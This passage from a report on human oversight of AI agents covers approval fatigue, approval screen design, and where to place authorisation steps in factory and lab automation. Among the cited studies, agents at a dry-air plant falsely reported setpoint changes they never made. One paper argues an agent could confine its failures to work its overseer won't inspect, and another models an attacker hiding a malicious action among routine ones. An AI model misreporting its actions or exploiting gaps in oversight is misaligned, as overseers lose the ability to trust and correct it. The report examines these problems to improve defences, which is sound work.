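
### Agents and the people who oversee them

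The older experiments used automation that did one fixed task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer": the more people rely on agents, the more they lose the abilities needed to supervise them. It is a position paper and reports no experiment, so its claims depend on the studies it cites and its reasoning from them.

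Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced programmers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code which passes its tests is correct. A production engineer who approves a plan and then checks only the final measurement is doing something similar. Other studies they cite concern people who used chatbots to write essays or get advice. One found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote with a language model, a result that Mitchell and colleagues describe as initial. None of the studies they describe in detail measured machine operators before and after months of supervising an agent.

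People who let a model write their essays get less practice at writing, which is Bainbridge's point about disuse. It doesn't follow that overseeing the model erodes their skill. The cause matters for the remedy. If it is lack of practice, an operator who regularly sets up and runs the mill by hand might supervise an agent for years without losing much skill.

The paper adds a feedback loop to the older argument. Developers often train AI models on people's approval, and judge deployed agents by measures such as how often users reject their work. A tired supervisor approves a confident, easy-to-skim summary without examining it. If the developer counts that approval as success, later versions of the agent will tend to produce more confident and less informative summaries, even if no one intends this, which makes careful checking harder still. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able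 to predict which work its overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to that work.

Bainbridge's machines couldn't do this, because they didn't change in response to the operator's inattention. The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem and don't measure it in a deployed system. If the supplier doesn't train the bracket agent on the engineer's approvals, the loop can't start in that cell, although the underlying model may already have learned the same habits from other users. The paper suggests auditing approvals against an independent measure of how good the oversight was. A workshop can use its measuring machine for this, by checking whether the brackets made under an approval were good.

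They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people judge the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise the actions an agent takes. This is only partly convincing, because it shows that adapting to agents is harder but leaves open whether people can do it. The second objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that people seldom read explanations closely, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet shown this and that current rules require oversight anyway.

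Their proposals include breaks, rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, regular practice without AI, and separating the overseer's job from the jobs of people who benefit from fast approval. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators trust it less. In the bracket cell, a supervisor could avoid this by occasionally slipping an oversized bracket into the tray and telling the operator afterwards that it was a test. The plant would then learn whether the operator is still measuring the brackets, without the planted error being counted against the agent.

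## Approval fatigue and the design of the approval screen

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many requests. An engineer who stops reading an agent's requests still has to press a button for each one. Unlike an operator who stops watching a display, the engineer leaves a record, but these approvals look the same in the log as careful ones. This makes approval fatigue easy to miss, but designers can do a lot about it because the software determines how many requests a person gets.

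A request typically took 33 seconds to answer on the consequence screen from Hossain and colleagues. At that rate, the engineer would need 33 hours to answer the bracket job's 3,600 possible requests, for a job with twenty hours of cutting.

### Dangerous commands among routine ones

The most direct test on people is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent that asked for permission to act. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the ordinary one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

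Fatigue can explain only part of this, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may not have understood it, or may not have cared about code that wasn't theirs. Those who got through more than 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

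In ordinary use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of such requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high rate is little evidence of approval fatigue. Customers reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they evidently don't approve everything out of habit, though they may simply have more opinions about plans than about commands.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. However, the agents received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code improved, so some of the extra approvals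 may have been deserved. The change was also modest, and *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, suggests that it may be too small to show up in word statistics from the reviewers' comments.

People also avoid approval requests by turning them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval played a part in 80. Prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files played a part in 31, some of which were also among the 80.

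### A model in which more requests give less safety

In June 2026, Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who tires. Software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person. The chance that this person catches a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(*r*<sub>min</sub>, 1 − *s* × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

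where *ℓ* is the number of requests answered so far, *C* is the number the person can answer before tiring, *s* is the loss with each further request, and *r*<sub>min</sub> is a floor. Turan set *s* to 0.02 and the floor to 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect up to the 25th request, catches half the dangerous actions at the 50th, and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards. At one request every twenty seconds, the bracket engineer would reach that floor in 22 minutes.

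A dangerous action can get through because the software didn't flag it for review or because a tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold for review reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second. Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which counted as dangerous.

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | The same, if the reviewer gets everything |
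|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Suppose the reviewer's reliability is down to 80% and ten dangerous requests are still to come. One more request now makes the reviewer two percentage points less likely to catch each of the ten, so the reviewer will catch 0.2 fewer of them on average. The extra request is worth sending only if its own chance of being dangerous is above 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%.

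Sending fewer requests works only if the software can tell risky actions from safe ones. If all 125 actions were equally risky, it would be best to send them all, because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of what arrives. So a plant that cuts requests at random would be less safe in this model.

An attacker could use the same weakness by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

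None of these figures comes from watching people review requests. Turan was the only person to label the actions, chose the fatigue curve, and used three personas played by a language model to estimate how much reviewers disagree. Turan acknowledges that the main result follows from the assumed curve and calls for a study with people. The fatigue model also assumes that reviewers don't recover during breaks and that they start out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% when fresh. The paper gives good reason not to assume that more requests are safer, but a plant can't use its table to set its own limit.

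### Checks that couldn't find the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well people check AI's work. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom said they had noticed their own lapses only when something went visibly wrong. Then 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, failed the supplied tests in another, and contained a defect that the tests didn't reveal in the remaining one. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions.

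Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. They were confident in their work whether or not they fixed the defect, and in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows where their checking failed.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk that the task's requirements raised | 40 |
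| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it (two more were fixed in other ways) | 26 |

In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the fault. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero. Similarly, an engineer in the bracket cell won't find a misplaced hole by measuring the thickness, however carefully.

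Six tasks are too few to test approval fatigue, and people improved during the session. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. The feedback, practice or both may have helped. They made extra checks about as often as before, but the checks were better targeted.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, although only six people were in that second group. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish good checking from bad, and eye tracking was unreliable, so a plant is unlikely to be able to identify inattentive approvers with a smartwatch.

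### Experienced users approve in bulk and interrupt more

Experienced users of coding agents are less likely to approve each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

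Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the data don't show whether the interruptions came in time. Users also have more occasions to interrupt an agent that runs without asking for approval. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports a similar mix among 17 experienced developers, who said they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result.

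Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding and office work, where people can often restore an earlier version of a file. An engineer who copied the experienced users' strategy at a milling machine would often interrupt after the cutter had spoiled the part.

### Inspectors who could see the reason

The best factory experiment is older and concerns judgements about finished products. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had Siemens factory workers approve or reject images of circuit boards, 200 per worker and 9,600 in all. An AI system gave each board a quality score. The experiment compared workers who saw only this score with workers who also saw a heat map marking the suspected defect.

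| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct AI judgements followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI judgements overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Average of the workers' typical decision times | 5.0 s | 4.9 s |

The AI alone found 92.9% of the defects. Workers who saw only its score were worse at finding defects than the system they were supposed to check, while those with the heat map were about as good. The heat map showed them where to look on a board they already understood, and it did not slow them down.

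The same paper reports a less encouraging result from 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions. Heat maps improved the radiologists' overall accuracy, but with the maps they overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong judgements, compared with 57.7% without them. An explanation can evidently make people follow a system more closely even when the system is wrong. The Siemens task also lasted at most 35 minutes, and 14% of the boards were defective, so it provides little evidence about how people would perform on a night shift with one bad request a month.

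In *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026) describe a robot-mounted camera they installed on a live production line at a kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey. The AI flags possible defects on cooker hoods, and the operator decides whether to accept each hood. Checking time per hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds. Operators reported less mental demand and looked at the product 82% less often.

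Ünal and colleagues present that drop as relief from visual work, which it may well be. But the defect detector was only about 85% accurate, and they don't report whether operators missed more of the defects it failed to flag. Most of its errors were false alarms, which an operator can correct by looking, but nothing prompts the operator to look when the detector misses a defect.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

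**Fewer requests.** Anthropic's falling catch rate supports asking people for fewer approvals, but only if something reliable takes over the checks they no longer make. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise 18 actions by an agent, seven of which went beyond its task. Letting people set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance cut requests from 18 to 10.9, but blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than asking about every action. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions when asked. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is better evidence against relying on such rules than against reducing requests.

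Showing the change and its consequence has the best support. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, fuller screens cut unsafe approvals by more than half, and correct answers about what was happening rose from 57% to 82%. Workload also rose, from 27 with the bare prompt to 43 with the consequence screen on a standard scale of 0 to 100. That is tolerable for five requests a day but probably not for five hundred. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Senoner and colleagues tested a description of what a machine was about to do.

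None of these studies tested requiring a typed reason or a measurement before approval. A typed reason is easy to fake, and engineers in a hurry will soon just type "ok". A measurement is more promising. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 26 of the 35 defects for which they had produced revealing evidence, but only 2 of the 36 for which they had not. However, better programmers probably produced better evidence, so requiring everyone to measure may help less than those figures suggest.

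**Planted test errors** are an excellent way to find out whether people are reading, as Anthropic's experiment showed. It is less certain that they make people more attentive. Practice with wrong diagnoses made people check more in the process-plant experiment described earlier, and Dissanayake and colleagues saw improvement after feedback. But if alertness fades after one correct task, a factory would need so many planted requests that they would add to the fatigue. The software must also make it impossible for a planted request to reach the machine.

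**Delays.** Disabling the approve button for ten seconds doesn't ensure that the approver uses the time to check the request. Yu and colleagues found that the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests sat in a queue, while the number of comments fell. Participants who fixed silent defects spent longer on the task, but fixing a defect itself takes time. None of these studies tested a forced delay.

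If two reviewers each had a 13.6% chance of catching a dangerous command, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one of them would catch it would be about 25% (1 − 0.864²). Two people reading the same bad screen will tend to make the same mistake, so the real gain would probably be smaller. A second reviewer is more useful if they have different information, such as a measurement taken at the machine.

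Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, but tested neither. Among reviewers who dealt with several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for three of the four agents. This is weak evidence that moving reviewers to another agent wouldn't make them careful again. Rotation can also replace a skilled reviewer with a weaker one. In the Python study, self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%.

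### A screen for the bracket cell

Suppose it is 11:30 on Friday and 150 brackets are finished. At the permitted feed of 2,000 mm a minute, the last 50 will take until 16:30, half an hour past the deadline. The agent asks to cut them at 2,500 mm a minute. The screen below is a proposal with invented figures, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Item | What the engineer sees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
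| The limit in force, word for word | "Cutting feed up to 2,000 mm a minute", approved Thursday 08:00 | Tested only together with other items, in office tasks |
| The exact change | 2,000 → 2,500 mm a minute, brackets 151 to 200 | Some benefit in office tasks |
| The physical consequence | Each cutter tooth takes a 25% thicker chip, which puts more load on the cutter and clamp. The job ends at 15:50 | Promising in office tasks, untested for machine commands |
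| What nobody can undo | A spoiled blank is scrap, and three spares are left | Untested |
| Where to look | A photograph of the end mill with the worn edge marked | Marked images helped Siemens inspectors, with mixed results for radiologists |
| Readings and gaps | Clamp at 63 bar, read five seconds ago. Wear at the new feed: no data | Untested separately |
| A measurement to enter | The thickness of bracket 150, taken by hand before the agent's own reading appears | Untested, with indirect support |
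| The result of refusing | The cell continues at 2,000 and finishes half an hour late | Untested |

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. The row on what cannot be undone follows that suggestion. Some participants described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so the screen should put the consequence directly above the buttons, with the supporting readings one tap away.

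The four controls need different labels and positions:

- **"Approve 2,500 for brackets 151–200"** names the permission it gives. It stays inactive until the engineer has entered the measurement, and pressing Enter doesn't trigger it. It has no "always allow" option beside it.
- **"Reject, stay at 2,000"** works immediately. The screen asks for a reason afterwards, since engineers in a hurry might approve a request just to avoid typing one.
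- **"Edit"** opens the proposed values. If the engineer enters 2,200, the software recalculates the consequences and asks for approval of that version. Closing the window approves nothing.
- **"Hold job"** stays in the same corner of every screen, away from the other three, and works without a measurement, a reason or a confirmation. It brings the cell to its approved safe state. The red emergency stop remains a separate physical button.

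These button choices are sensible precautions against slips, but none of the studies compared them with alternatives. A plant could test them in dry runs that mix good and bad requests, counting both the good requests people refuse and the bad ones they approve.

Such a trial would need roughly 290 bad requests per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 30% and a 20% rate of bad approvals, at the usual 5% significance level. Hossain and colleagues had 120 per screen, which left the advantage of their consequence screen over the plain log uncertain. One workshop will never collect 290 per screen, so the company that sells the approval software is better placed to run the trial, with engineers from many of its customers.

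## Where to place authorisation steps in the workflow

A good approval screen is of little use if the agent asks for approval of the wrong actions. The plant has to choose which actions need a person's approval, and each added authorisation step takes time and draws attention away from the others.

### Five questions about an action

Before adding an authorisation step, the engineer should check whether a fixed limit would work instead. If the engineer can specify what makes a cut unacceptable, such as a feed rate above 2,000 mm a minute, the controller can reject every such cut within milliseconds. People should decide the cases that no limit covers, such as whether a customer would rather have brackets delivered late or made with a worn tool.

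The engineer should also ask whether anyone can undo the action. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a guide to configuring factory agents, suggests checking how long it takes to restore the previous state and whether anything outside the software will act on the result before then. A production line acts on a command immediately, so the guide treats such commands as irreversible.

Where to place an authorisation step depends more on a command's worst outcome than on its usual one. HiveMQ points out that the same command can change an alarm threshold on one sensor or across a whole site, and advises choosing the level of oversight for the widest effect. If the worst outcome is an injury, the machine needs an interlock as well as human approval.

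Some failures may also leave no time to ask for approval. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulated a chemical plant that makes acetone and broke its pumps one at a time. When the pump that returns liquid to the distillation column failed and nobody intervened, the plant shut itself down in about seven minutes. When the feed pump failed, the shutdown took 71 minutes. The remedy in both cases is to start the standby pump. An operator could approve this in time after a feed pump failure, but the agent needs permission in advance to do it when the return pump fails.

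The last question is whether the person asked can judge the request. An engineer at home can easily say which revision of the drawing is current, but can't see whether a blank is sitting straight in the clamp, so asking them about the blank only adds a delay.

### When asking pays

The engineer can combine most of these questions in one calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches the error, *L* the loss it would cause, and *c* the cost of asking, including the time the machine stands idle. Asking pays when

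*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

As an illustration, suppose an action has a 0.5% chance of being wrong (*p*), an error costs $8,000 (*L*) and asking a reviewer costs $30 (*c*). If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, each request saves an average of 0.005 × 0.8 × $8,000 = $32, which is $2 more than it costs. If a tired reviewer catches only 40%, each request saves $16, for a net loss of $14. The reviewer must catch 75% of errors to break even. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate each request would save $5.44.

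An authorisation step can be worthwhile at the start of a shift and wasteful by the end, even though the action and its risks are the same. Extra requests also reduce the value of the important ones. Suppose an engineer gets five requests a day, each with a 5% chance of error, and catches 80% of the errors. Each request is worth $320 before the cost of asking. The plant then adds forty requests a day, each with a 0.5% chance of error, and the engineer's catch rate falls to 40%. After the cost of asking, the new requests lose $14 each, or $560 a day. The original five lose half their value, another $800 a day.

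The simple formula leaves out the cost of refusing good requests. If the reviewer wrongly refuses one good request in twenty, and each refusal costs $100, asking costs about $5 more. That brings the cost of the step to $35, which is more than the $32 it is worth.

Fixed limits change the result more. A limit that blocks four out of five errors reduces *p* from 0.5% to 0.1%, and asking about the remaining actions is then worth $6.40 even with an alert reviewer. The plant should therefore install its limits first, then decide which requests are still worth making.

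Early values of *p* should be cautious, as with the checking schedule. The formula also uses the average loss, so a small workshop that couldn't survive an $80,000 loss may reasonably pay more than the average to avoid it.

### Limits that refuse without asking

Agents have worked within such limits on real equipment at a dry-air plant in Daejeon, South Korea. The plant is a test installation built from commercial machines. It supplies the very dry air that some factories need, and several research groups use it daily. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language-model agents change its setpoints, but only through a separate piece of software that checked each command in this order:

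1. Is this setpoint on the list for the current run?
2. Is the value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person recently changed anything on the plant?
4. Does the change respect the absolute limits, the largest permitted step, the hourly and cumulative limits on change, and the waiting time since the last change?

If the command passed, the software wrote the new value, read it back and logged it. It logged refused commands too.

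In each run, the agent could change one setpoint. In eight runs the task was to raise the dew point of the air leaving a test chamber, and in six it was to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C. The agents brought the reading into its target band in 12 of the 14 runs, including all eight dew-point runs. In both failed runs, the chamber started warmer than its natural equilibrium. In one, the agent sent no command for three hours, and the other ended after five refusals in a row.

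The software refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen of those refused named a setpoint that the run didn't allow. Joo and Kim had told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could use, so the agents found out by being refused. Eleven of the fifteen tried to change the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's notes recommend adjusting together with the supply air. The fixed list refused these requests without taking up anyone's time. An engineer might well have approved them, because they were sensible even though they were outside the scope.

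Nine other commands exceeded the limit on cumulative change, and an authorisation step would have been useful for these. In the temperature task, the limit allowed a rise of only about 0.5 °C, which was inside the target band but short of the 0.6 °C goal. Someone who knows the plant could decide whether to relax the limit, and there would be time to ask them because the chamber takes hours to respond.

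The third check should prevent an agent from overriding a change an operator has just made by hand. Nobody made manual changes during the runs, so the trial didn't test this check.

In at least four runs, agents reported setpoint changes they hadn't made. One agent sent no commands for more than three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with readings that supposedly confirmed them. This is another reason for an approval screen to use data from the command log and the sensors rather than the agents' reports.

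### A short list of commands

A plant can also restrict the kinds of command an agent may give. In OperAItor, the agent can change a setpoint within a range, change the feed rate, start a standby pump, request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It can't move a valve directly, and eleven automatic safety functions are outside its control.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios. Without an agent, 18 of them ended in a plant stop. They then compared five ways of checking an agent's commands. The table shows the results for two small models in the main series of tests.

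| Check before a command takes effect | Plant stops in 20, GPT-5 nano | Plant stops in 20, Llama 3.2 3B | Seconds per decision, GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the command is valid | 7 | 13 | 8 |
| A second call to the same model, as a judge | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| A simulation of the next 30 minutes | 7 | 12 | 118 |
| Written rules | 5 | 7 | 28 |
| Written rules and a simulation | 7 | 9 | 99 |

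The written rules require checking whether the agent has authority for the action in the plant's current state, whether trusted plant data support the action, whether the agent has followed the required procedure, and whether anyone can reverse the action's effect. An action with more serious consequences, such as venting hydrogen, also needs a recovery plan.

Each scenario ran only once, so the differences for GPT-5 nano could be due to chance. Llama's improvement from 13 stops to 7 is more convincing, but the refusals may not have caused it. The rules also required the model to fill in a structured record, which may have guided it towards a useful command.

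The simulated plant was paused while the agent and the checks ran. With a third model, Mistral 7B, a decision with the simulation check took 405 seconds on average, nearly all of the seven minutes available after the first pump failure, and that excludes the time needed to detect the failure. An automatic check, like a human one, can therefore use up too much of the time available to respond.

Restricting which commands an agent can issue doesn't make each command safe. In one scenario, a tank was leaking, and an agent whose commands had no further check lowered the tank's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no agent intervened.

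In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, no single command that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could keep the plant within its limits. The agent should then hand over to an operator, who would have to act before the plant tripped, nine to thirteen minutes after the first fault. If nobody answers, a controlled shutdown has to begin early enough to finish before the trip.

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) gave agents similar powers over the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use to test control systems. The agents could change nine setpoints, switch on control loops that engineers had already designed, run one of four audited procedures (such as a 25% production cut), do nothing, or order a shutdown. Software checked each command against fixed limits. For setpoint changes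 and new control loops, it also simulated the next six hours with and without the change.

The plant tripped in 15 of 39 runs with only basic automatic control, and in 3 of 156 runs with an agent in charge, across four model configurations. With a full conventional control system, it had no trips in 39 runs and made more product than with any of the agents.

The agents' main fault was acting when they didn't need to. In 60 of the runs, the plant would have stayed within its limits without help, but the agents intervened in 40 of them. The plant did not trip in 39 of those 40 runs. In the other, an agent made five changes over about six hours, which together drained a vessel until the plant tripped.

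Every change that took effect in the three tripped runs had passed the checks. The simulation tested each command separately over six hours, but the runs tripped after 11 to 22 hours, when several changes had combined.

These results suggest two places for an authorisation step. One is before the agent's first change, when the forecast shows that the plant will stay within its limits anyway. There are then hours to ask an experienced operator, who can judge whether anything needs doing. Alhazmi proposes an automatic block for such cases. In a small pilot, a cautious version reduced the share of time the agent ran the plant without an operator from 100% to 41%, so this restraint would create a lot of work for people.

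An authorisation step also belongs after several changes in a row, when someone should review their combined effect. Alhazmi recommends that software check whole sequences of changes. A plant without such software could require a person's approval for the third change within a few hours, though nobody has tested that threshold.

### Every change, or the code once

Laboratory software often separates actions that change something from those that don't. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent for EOS, a system that coordinates laboratory instruments and robots. The agent can read data and check device states freely, but it needs the user's explicit approval for every operation that changes the state of the laboratory.

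This rule is easy to apply, and nobody has to list the dangerous actions in advance. But it is crude, because it requires approval for a minor administrative change just as it does for submitting a campaign, which in one demonstration meant thirty experiments.

In simulated tests, the agent wrote a correct colour-mixing protocol at the first attempt in 63 of 65 trials (97%). Most of its errors across all the tests came from assuming something it should have asked the scientist about. In one protocol it assumed that a balance didn't need zeroing. In another it optimised only the yield of a crystallisation, although the original process also optimised purity and the removal of impurities. A scientist could easily approve either protocol, because both were valid and looked complete.

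A better remedy is for the agent to ask the scientist questions before it writes the protocol. When Angelopoulos and colleagues let the agent ask questions, it identified that nobody had specified the objectives and asked for them. The scientist knows the objectives better than the agent does and can state them in a few seconds.

PUDA, software through which agents operate laboratory instruments, moves most of the human review to before the experiment (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Engineers write and review a small program, called a driver, for each instrument. The driver offers a few named commands, such as dispensing a given volume. During a run, the agent chooses a command and fills in the values, and PUDA checks the command's name, inputs, data types and ranges. The agent can't rewrite the driver during the run. A coding agent may help improve it between runs, but the new version must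 be reviewed before use.

This replaces thousands of approvals with one review of a short program, which an engineer can do carefully and at a convenient time. But a valid command can still be wrong in the circumstances, for example if the agent dispenses a permitted volume into a vial that is already full. PUDA makes human approval optional for riskier actions such as heating a reactor, applying a voltage or using up samples. Several laboratories have installed PUDA, but the paper reports no test of how well its checks catch bad commands. (The Toronto chromatography trial took a middle course, with one approval covering a whole campaign's limits.)

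Some changes are too technical to judge from an approval screen. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, studied lines that wind film or foil from one roll to another under steady tension. Their agent adjusts the controller's internal settings, which few operators could assess by reading them. Each proposed change has to pass three tests in simulation:

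- The motors stay within their limits on torque and on how fast the torque changes.
- The controller performs better than it does with the current settings.
- The error stays tolerable even if the simulation's description of the machine is somewhat wrong.

The first controller had a typical tension error of 0.38 newtons in the simulation used to select it, but 2.36 newtons on the "real" line, which was a second simulation with deliberately different properties. Two rounds of changes reduced the error on that line to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a conventional controller. Li and colleagues write that their method "ensures zero unsafe deployments", but simulation alone can't establish that, and tests on hardware are still to come. A change that passes should get a trial at low speed with someone watching before it gets full permission.

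### What the software does by default

If nobody chooses where to put the authorisation steps, their placement depends on the software's default settings. HiveMQ's *Act* describes a product, still in public preview, for building agents that respond to live factory data. By default, a new agent carries out every action immediately, without asking for approval.

A builder can assign an action to one of three levels: autonomous, supervised or controlled. At the supervised level, the agent waits for an answer. If none comes within five minutes, the default is "Continue", so the agent acts as if someone had approved.

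HiveMQ describes the controlled level, which is for serious actions, as running an action only after explicit approval. But the default fallback in the same guide is "Continue", and HiveMQ tells builders to select "reject" for controlled actions. A plant should explicitly set the fallback to "reject", then leave a test request unanswered to see what happens.

For nights and other unstaffed hours, one option in the guide is to request approval, wait briefly, and run the action automatically if nobody responds. This option is for actions that can tolerate running without approval. For those actions the request achieves very little, so the plant might as well let the agent act and have someone read the log in the morning.

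Another setting lets the agent act alone when its confidence is above a threshold, such as 95%. The language model produces this number itself. Given the false reports at the dry-air plant, engineers should be reluctant to use it to decide whether anyone checks the agent's work.

The most questionable part of HiveMQ's *Act on Data* is its treatment of stops. The guide places stopping a production line in the highest risk category, which always requires approval. In its worked example, an agent finds that a product measurement has failed its quality check and requests approval to stop the line. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the software rejects the request and production continues.

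Continuing to run when an approval request goes unanswered may be right for a glass furnace, where an unplanned stop could ruin the equipment. The bracket cell should hold instead, because a needless hold loses some machine time, while running on after an unanswered request at two in the morning could produce scrap until the day shift arrives.

### The bracket job from order to shipment

In the bracket job, asking for approval before every cycle would make no sense, because even a perfect reviewer would save only two cents per cycle, as calculated earlier. Reviewing the whole program once is a much better use of the engineer's time. If the program has a 2% chance of containing an error that would cause the €9,900 collision, and the engineer would catch half of such errors, the review is worth €99.

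The table proposes where to put the steps. Its details are invented, like the rest of the job, and nobody has tried this arrangement.

| Stage | Who decides | Reason | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order arrives | The process engineer confirms the drawing, alloy and quantity | A wrong assumption here could spoil all 200 brackets | Nothing starts |
| Buying the blanks | The manager approves the purchase | The supplier may not take back blanks cut to size | The agent buys nothing, and a deputy gets the request |
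| Program and scope | The process engineer, after a simulation. The safety engineer approves the safety limits and exits | One review covers every cut | The job doesn't start |
| First bracket | The operator measures it and releases the rest | The simulation may have missed something | The cell holds with the clamp empty |
| Each load, cut and unloading | No person. The server and the PLC check the limits | The requests would be too many and too fast | No request to answer |
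| Every tenth bracket | The operator measures it by hand | An unnoticed fault can then spoil about ten parts at most | The cell holds |
| The rack is empty | The operator refills it and confirms | Someone has to be there anyway | The cell waits |
| The agent wants to exceed a limit | The process engineer, and the safety engineer if it affects anyone's safety | The fixed limits don't cover exceptions | The old limits stay in force, and the cell holds if it can't continue within them |
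| A fault or a bad measurement | No person for the hold. An entitled person for the restart, except after a minor cause on the agreed list | A needless hold costs little, but a restart needs knowledge of the cause | The cell stays on hold, and a deputy gets the request |
| Thursday, 22:00 | The process engineer decides whether to run overnight | Someone has to be there to measure brackets and respond to faults | The cell holds until 07:00 |
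| Shipment | The process engineer checks the count and the measurements | Bad brackets are much harder to deal with once the customer has them | The brackets stay in the workshop, and a deputy gets the request |

If nothing goes wrong, this comes to six planned decisions, about twenty quick measurements and a few refills, instead of 3,600 requests.

Under this plan, the agent never gains a new permission when a request goes unanswered, but the wait can delay the job. The bracket job has enough slack to wait overnight. If it were due at 06:00 on Friday and had six hours of cutting left at 22:00 on Thursday, an unanswered request would make it late. In that case, the engineer should decide about the night run when setting the scope on Thursday morning. This adds almost no work because the engineer is already reviewing the job, and it leaves the rest of the day to find someone for the night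 shift.

A chemical reactor may not be able to wait safely for human approval in the middle of a batch. Its main authorisation step is best placed just before the feed starts, while the vessel can still stand idle safely. Once the reaction is under way, the plant needs pre-approved actions, such as starting a standby cooling pump, and a tested shutdown procedure in case those aren't enough.

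## What European law requires of human control over machinery

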